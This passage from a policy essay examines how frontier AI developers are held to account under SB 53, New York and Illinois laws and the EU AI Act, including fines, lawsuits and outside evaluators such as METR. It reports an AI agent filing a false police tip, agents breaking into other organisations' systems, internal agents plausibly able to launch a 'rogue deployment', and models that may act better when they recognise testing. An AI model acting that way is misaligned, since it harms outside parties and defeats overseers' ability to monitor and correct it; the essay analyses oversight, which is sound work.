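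No state office could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the company has to sort them first. That gives it a lot of influence over what a regulator sees, especially if its own model does much of the sorting. A regulator could check the sorting without repeating it, for example by examining a random sample of the events the company classed as minor. SB 53 does not give regulators the access to those records that they would need.

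The fourth incident also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines. It happened in January but was not discovered until August. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the act had covered the incident, a company that did not look for seven months could still have reported on time. In this case, the prospect of showing the records to an outsider led to the discovery.

A lower reporting threshold would bring in more warning signs, but also more trivial reports. The extra work might be manageable. If developers sent Cal OES 1,000 reports a year and each took four hours to review initially, two or three full-time employees could review them. But those employees would need to be good at spotting the few reports that mattered, and such people are hard for a state agency to hire.

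### What does a developer owe to people its models affect?

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

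CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports the department's complaint that it had heard nothing for months. Such a delay includes the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to report it. A deadline for notice would shorten only the second part, and the company would have to monitor its models while they were working to shorten the first.

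None of the state laws would have helped the police. The tip injured nobody, so it was not a critical safety incident. Even if it had been, SB 53 would have required the developer to report it to Cal OES, which is in a different state from the police. Cal OES could then have shared the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it would not have had to. The act has no general duty to tell the people whom an incident affects. Its closest requirement is to warn an authority within 24 hours, which applies only if lives are in imminent danger.

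SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim when its AI model breaks into somebody else's computer. By contrast, when hackers steal personal data from a company, California generally gives the company 30 days from discovery to tell the residents whose data it was. Victims need such notice because they cannot repair their systems, warn their customers or sue over a break-in they don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the July incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach one.

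Anthropic notified the organisations in all of these cases, and it briefed the White House on those involving government agencies. It explains in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it left the organisations unnamed at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable argument for separating the duty to notify from the duty to publish. The affected organisation should hear quickly and in detail, so that it can find and undo whatever the model did. It may also have the best claim to decide whether the public learns its name, a choice Philadelphia's police made when they spoke publicly.

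The police also have a claim to an explanation, based on what Bovens and colleagues call harm to someone's rights or interests. The actual harm was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time, raised a family's hopes or brought suspicion on an innocent person. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, police officials met representatives of Anthropic after learning about the tip. No frontier AI law required this meeting. A big-city police department can probably get a meeting with an AI company whenever it wants one, but the owner of a small website that a model has tampered with may struggle to get a response.

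## What penalties can frontier AI developers face?

Philadelphia's police could complain to Anthropic about the false tip, but no frontier AI law gave them a way to penalise the company. Regulators, courts and customers can all make a developer lose money, and some can force it to change what it does. These penalties differ mainly in what triggers them. Some require a broken rule or a false statement, others require an injury, and a customer can usually leave for any reason.

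| Penalty | Who can impose it | What triggers it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | A missing document, false statement, unreported incident or breach of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Fine under New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
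| Fine under Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same, or (from 2028) a missed audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration penalty in New York and Illinois, from 2027 | The state office that handles registration | Operating without a disclosure statement, or false information in it | $1,000 a day |
| Fine under the EU AI Act | European Commission | A broken rule, a bad or missing answer, or refusal of access to a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
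| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model in the EU | European Commission | A need to secure compliance or reduce a serious risk | Lost European sales |
| Consumer-protection or nuisance suit | A court, usually if a state sues | Deceptive or unfair conduct, or harm to the public | Fines, damages and orders |
| Private damages | A court, if an injured person sues | Harm | Depends on the harm |
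| Loss of a government contract | The government customer | Whatever the contract or procurement law allows | The contract, and perhaps later ones |
| Loss of customers, investors, staff or reputation | Anyone who deals with the company | Anything they object to | No fixed limit |

### Fines under the frontier AI laws

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets SB 53's fines, which apply only to large frontier developers. The amount depends on how severe the violation was, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

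Causing harm does not by itself make a developer liable for a fine under SB 53. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, its developer would face no fine under the law as long as it had followed its safety framework, described it honestly and reported the deaths on time. A developer that skipped a promised biological weapons test could be liable even if nobody was harmed. This is sensible in a law meant to work before a disaster, but it makes the fine depend on what the company promised.

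SB 53 does not penalise a company for withdrawing a safety commitment if it publishes the new framework and a justification on time. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion piece in Just Security by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, describes one such withdrawal. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place, but it largely dropped this commitment when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

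New York copied most of California's list. The RAISE Act's penalty section, *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), triples the maximum penalty for repeat offenders and expressly rules out private lawsuits under the act. It also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a fine for failing to have the annual audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and even if the audit finds a breach, the attorney general has to go to court.

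Both states also make registration a condition of doing business. New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is small for a rule that sounds like a licence requirement. At $1,000 a day, a company could go unregistered for almost three years before it owed $1 million.

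None of the three state laws lists refusing to answer a follow-up question as grounds for a fine. It is not clear that a state could fine a developer that files a proper incident report and then ignores questions about it, although a misleading reply might count as a false statement. In Bovens's terms, the states can punish failures in the information stage but few in the discussion stage.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives a misleading answer, ignores a request, breaks the act's substantive rules or denies access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

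Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximum fines. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) preserves an earlier version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct, which the current penalty section does not mention.

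### How large must a fine be to deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *L* is everything the company would then lose, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

The state laws treat a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected cost of a violation is $100,000. On these numbers, the company would break any rule that cost more than that to follow.

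A safety test can easily cost more than that, mainly because of the delay. Suppose that the biological weapons test would delay a new model by two weeks, and that the model would raise the company's sales by 20%. The delay would cost the company about $3.8 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not make the test financially worthwhile even if it were certain, and at a 10% chance of punishment the fine would have to exceed $38 million.

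The leading developers are far bigger than this. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That revenue has probably grown since, but $20 billion is a convenient figure for comparison.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes |
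| Expected cost of a $1 million fine at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum EU fine | €15 million | $600 million |
| Time needed to earn the maximum EU fine | 11 days or slightly more | 11 days |
| Expected cost of the maximum EU fine at a 10% chance | €1.5 million | $60 million |

Unlike the state maximum, the European maximum grows with the company, but so do the gains from breaking a rule. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the same two-week delay would cost about $154 million in sales. For skipping the test to lose money on average, the Commission would need about a 26% chance of catching the company and imposing the full $600 million fine. Regulators seldom start with the maximum, and with a smaller fine the chance of catching and fining the company would have to be higher.

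These calculations count each lapse as one violation. SB 53's penalty section has no rule for counting violations, and a court might find several in one release if the company skipped a test, misdescribed it and left it out of the transparency report. Three maximum fines would still total less than what the delay cost even the smaller company.

SB 53's maximum fines can also make hiding an incident cheaper than reporting it. If a report revealed that the company had breached its framework, the company might have to pay $1 million. If the company hid the incident and was found out, it would owe up to $2 million, so hiding it is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%.

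The formula also treats the company as one person, but an executive who approves an early release may be promoted for it while the shareholders pay the fine. Even a small fine could have some effect if it embarrassed that executive in front of the board. If everyone involved expected to have left before the case ended, the fine could have little effect even if it were large.

### Why an order or a damaged reputation may cost more

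Fines are only part of *L*. If the larger company lost 1% of its business after a scandal, its revenue would fall by $200 million a year, which is 200 times the maximum fine for a first violation of any of the state laws. Exposure alone could cause this loss, because customers can leave without waiting for a court to rule. Investors could also become more reluctant to fund the company's next data centre, and researchers who joined to work on safety could leave for a competitor.

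A government would be unwise to count on any of this. Most customers cannot tell whether a missing test matters, and the obvious alternatives may have similar problems. A company that expects to lose $200 million if a failure becomes public has a far stronger reason to conceal it than one that expects only a fine. The loss may also have nothing to do with accountability, as when the hospital group cancelled its contract without asking for an explanation.

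A regulator's order is easier to direct at a particular danger. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. These are called requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101.

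Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and has to withdraw its models there for three months. It would lose $1 billion in sales. Even a 1% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $10 million, which is 100 times the expected cost of a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. A withdrawal would also stop Europeans from using a dangerous model, whereas a company can pay a fine and keep selling it.

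In September 2026 the Commission publicly raised the possibility of using this power. When a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

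The threat has two weaknesses. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw a model that Europeans depend on. And a recall does nothing about a dangerous model that only the company's own researchers use, although the threat to its other models might still make the company more careful.

### Lawsuits over deception and harm

Older laws can apply to conduct that the frontier AI laws don't cover. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable even though the chatbot had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, made minors dependent on it and collected young children's data without their parents' consent. The state still has to prove these allegations.

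Florida has to prove different things for each of its claims against OpenAI. The consumer-protection claims require deceptive or unfair practices, and the state can collect a fine of up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. For negligence, Florida has to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused harm. The product liability claims require a defect or an inadequate warning, but not carelessness. Public nuisance covers harm to the health or safety of the community, and a court can order OpenAI to end the harm as well as to pay.

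The total fine could be large. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court may well count violations differently, and it could set a much lower amount for each one.

Florida's negligence claim is also relevant to the skipped test, because the state accuses OpenAI of failing to test ChatGPT's safety adequately. According to the complaint, Altman personally pushed to release an earlier model, GPT-4o, without sufficient safety review. Negligence law can therefore apply to a company that never promised to run a test, which SB 53 cannot easily do. But the state has to connect the missing test to an injury, which might be impossible if the test was for a danger that never materialised. Florida also wants to hold Altman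 personally liable. If it succeeds, the person who approves a release would risk losing more than a share of the company's profits.

The case has moved slowly. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to the state courts in September, so the parties spent part of the first three months on which court should hear it. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This would be a far heavier penalty than anything in SB 53. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

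Florida's argument for the injunction could make developers less candid. The attorney general contends that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology, as Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. Developers sometimes warn publicly about what they cannot yet control, and those warnings are useful to everyone else. If a court treats such a warning as grounds for halting a company's work, other companies' lawyers will probably advise against issuing one. But a court could hardly ignore a company's own statement that its product is dangerous.

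Injured people can also sue developers. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes OpenAI's request that a federal court dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information from a chatbot to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court accepts the second argument, the plaintiffs will be unable to rely on product liability and will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

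Damages suit ordinary injuries better than catastrophes. In principle, they make a developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm without a regulator having to specify how. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. OpenAI is valued at over $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. If a disaster did $2 trillion of damage, more than half of the cost would fall on other people even if the victims won every case and the company kept its full value throughout the litigation, which it wouldn't. Shareholders would lose the same amount in a disaster that ruins the company whether it did $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage.

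### Did the Defense Department hold Anthropic to account?

Government customers can act against a developer without proving a violation in court. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work, including work for other contractors. The Just Security piece connects the dispute to chief executive Dario Amodei's refusal to let the government use the company's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and reports that some commentators suspected political retaliation.

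This was a serious penalty, but it did little for answerability. The department knew which uses Anthropic refused to allow and why, and it objected to the restrictions themselves, not to a missing report or an evasive answer. The dispute was also not about the safety commitment that Anthropic dropped in the same month. One could call the label a sanction, because a customer judged a company's conduct and imposed a loss, but the department seems to have applied the standard that a supplier should not limit how the military uses its product. A developer could learn from this that safety restrictions are bad for business.

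A government that wanted to hold developers accountable through contracts would have to write the standard down beforehand. The contract could require the developer to run a biological weapons test on every new version, explain any missed test within ten days, and give up 5% of its monthly fee for each month without an adequate explanation. If the fee were $10 million a month, the penalty would be $500,000 each time. The developer would know what it had to explain and to whom, and the official in charge could prove a breach fairly easily. That official might still prefer not to pursue it, for the reasons Girth's managers gave.

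Such a contract also covers only what the customer cares about. A defence ministry might insist on reliable answers and secure servers but have little interest in whether the same model is safe for teenagers. The public has no say in these negotiations and may not be able to read the contract that results.

### Has anyone paid a penalty yet?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a fine under a frontier AI law. New York and Illinois cannot impose fines until their laws take effect in January, and California's law is less than a year old. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, seeking a penalty.

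EU enforcement has so far reached the stage of requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated incidents at AI companies as the first test of those powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered such incidents. An early request for information is better evidence against forum drift than a quick fine, because the office cannot judge a company's conduct until it knows what happened. If nothing follows for a year or two, the requests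 will look like weaker evidence.

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in May OpenAI had published the framework the law requires. The company promised in it to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three in each category, and take precautions based on the tier.

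OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but according to the Midas Project, that framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

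If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but did not disclose them, it may have published incomplete transparency reports, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments its framework calls for and their results. OpenAI could reply that its other tests covered the same risks under different names. That defence might work for cyberattacks, which the older framework does assess, but it is much less convincing for loss of control if the Midas Project has described that framework correctly.

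The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum for three violations would be $3 million. If a court counted each of the four missing tiers as a separate violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would be $12 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every five hours or so. An authoritative finding that OpenAI had ignored its own safety framework would probably hurt it more than the fine.

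The Midas Project found the problem by comparing two sets of public documents, which is how SB 53's disclosure rules should work. But only the attorney general can sue, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer the complaint or explain a decision not to act. If no case follows, the Midas Project may never learn whether anyone asked OpenAI for an explanation, or whether OpenAI had a good one.

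## What can outside evaluators achieve without the power to punish?

The Midas Project could only compare documents that OpenAI had published. Developers let some outside evaluators question staff and see unpublished material, such as test results. These evaluators cannot fine a developer, sue it or order it to withdraw a model, so their work is the closest thing in the AI industry to answerability without sanction. They also usually have no legal right to an answer, which makes them weaker than the regulator in case (b).

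The best-documented example is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models.

### How METR reviews a risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the argument.

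Anthropic gave METR the complete draft of its report, the redacted version it planned to publish, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR sent back a checklist asking Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind METR's assessment, then followed up in writing and in calls with key staff. It asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

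METR then published a written judgement that rated the evidence and reasoning for each major claim and stated whether METR agreed. Anthropic claimed, for example, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but objected that a model might act on bad goals without spelling them out in the written reasoning that Anthropic examined.

METR also compared the two versions of the report and commented on what Anthropic had removed. The redactions were small and covered subjects such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought the published reasons for them were good enough on balance, and it identified the few that mattered to its own conclusions. A reader who sees only a blacked-out sentence can't know any of this. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company justifies its own redactions and nobody else has to check them.

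The procedure covers Bovens's information and discussion stages well, but only if the company is honest, because METR cannot search an office or question anyone under oath. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they are published, so a company might be punishable in California for lying to METR, but it cannot be punished for declining to talk.

### What the reviews found and changed

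In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR had raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review. These fell to 3 and 9 in the published version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that the drafting process and the work of both review teams led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen. They say it also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Because they credit the drafting and both teams together, METR's share of the influence is unclear.

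Anthropic gave METR two versions of its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR reviewed both and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier one. This is sensible, because a company that corrects its account after hearing criticism could otherwise make the criticism look unfounded. METR again agreed that the risk was very low. Its main worry, described in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model before METR finished its review.

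METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that a reader who saw only the published summary could not have found. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also reviewed a revised version and expected Anthropic to publish similar corrections.

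In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

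METR published two more documents on 5 November. In one, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A finding like this could matter to a forum with more power. If the threshold is part of the safety framework that California requires Anthropic to follow, the state's attorney general could ask what the company did when its models approached the threshold.

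The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. Its main finding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them. In 2025, METR had seen less and the redactions were minor. Deeper access seems to have given METR a better view of the company but made its conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

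### One report on four companies

METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for the agents within months.

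The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and explained why. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redactions mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

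METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out doubtful claims is ordinary caution, but discouraging comparisons is harder to defend because a customer or legislator might most want to know which of the four companies was doing worst.

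Because companies were free to leave silently, readers of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when METR began to find serious faults. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the four companies that stayed could have been the ones with the least to hide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

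On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

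OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, with access similar to an employee's | Its conclusions, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
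| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report, after redactions, with no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

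Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This does not force OpenAI to answer, but it makes refusals public, which is arguably a consequence.

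The ban on results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because these can include OpenAI's most capable models. However, Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has given this committee authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Transluce cannot delay a release itself, but it can inform people who can, much as an audit office informs a parliament. The committee might not act on an unfavorable report, and the Dutch oversight boards are not an encouraging precedent.

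Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

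OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is standard practice for security flaws, since publishing too early would help attackers. There is much less reason to wait if evaluators find that the company skipped a promised test, and a delay could let it release the model before anyone outside knew.

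None of the published arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release, although some people have proposed such a power. Nothing appears to prevent a company from ending or declining to renew an arrangement, either. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor's authority comes from law, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. This is Gyges's main objection to METR's role at Anthropic, along with METR's small staff and what METR calls "strong social ties" between some of its employees and people at AI companies.

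### When the company chooses its own auditor

Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR gets most of its money from donors, but it says on its website that AI companies have given it model access and tokens (credits for running models). An evaluator that depends on a developer for these is not fully independent, even if the developer never pays it. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, its business partner in selling services based on Claude.

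The best evidence on the effects of such dependence comes from industrial pollution in India. Certain factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their emissions and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system in a sample of 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

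Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer. The false reports therefore had more to do with the auditors' incentives than with their characters.

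The factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. But honest auditors probably did not achieve this alone, because the regulator could close factories and was most likely to punish extreme violations. Accurate reports made the threat of punishment more credible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors without the power to punish can become much more truthful. It is weaker evidence that truthful reports would change a company's behaviour if nobody could act on them. Because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, it is also unclear which mattered most.

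METR's reviews look very different from the Gujarat audits under the old system. METR wrote that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and probably overestimated its own monitoring, which an auditor who wanted only to please the company would not have written. METR's staff care about AI risk and have a reputation to protect, whereas a Gujarat auditor who reported a violation could expect mainly to lose a customer. But commercial firms may enter the business as demand for audits grows, especially once Illinois requires them in 2028, and some of them will compete to please developers.

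A government could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment by funding evaluators centrally and choosing which one reviews each developer. There are few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would offer less variety than it did in Gujarat. A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of the first one's work. This would be easiest for questions with definite answers, such as whether a test took place. It would be harder for the chance that a model is hiding its goals, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure pollution from a chimney.

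### May employees speak freely to evaluators?

Even an evaluator working inside a developer's offices depends on employees to tell it which documents to ask for. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

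OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the researchers had shared.

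Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes him as the technical point of contact for two outside evaluators on that investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models' behaviour. He believes OpenAI fired him and his colleagues for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three dismissed employees said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

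Both accounts could be partly true. A contact person can have permission to answer an evaluator's questions and still send something that policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers sent and what they had permission to send. But colleagues may become more careful even without knowing who was right. If an engineer is unsure whether telling METR about a skipped test counts as cooperation or a leak, saying nothing is the safer choice. SB 53 offers little reassurance because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

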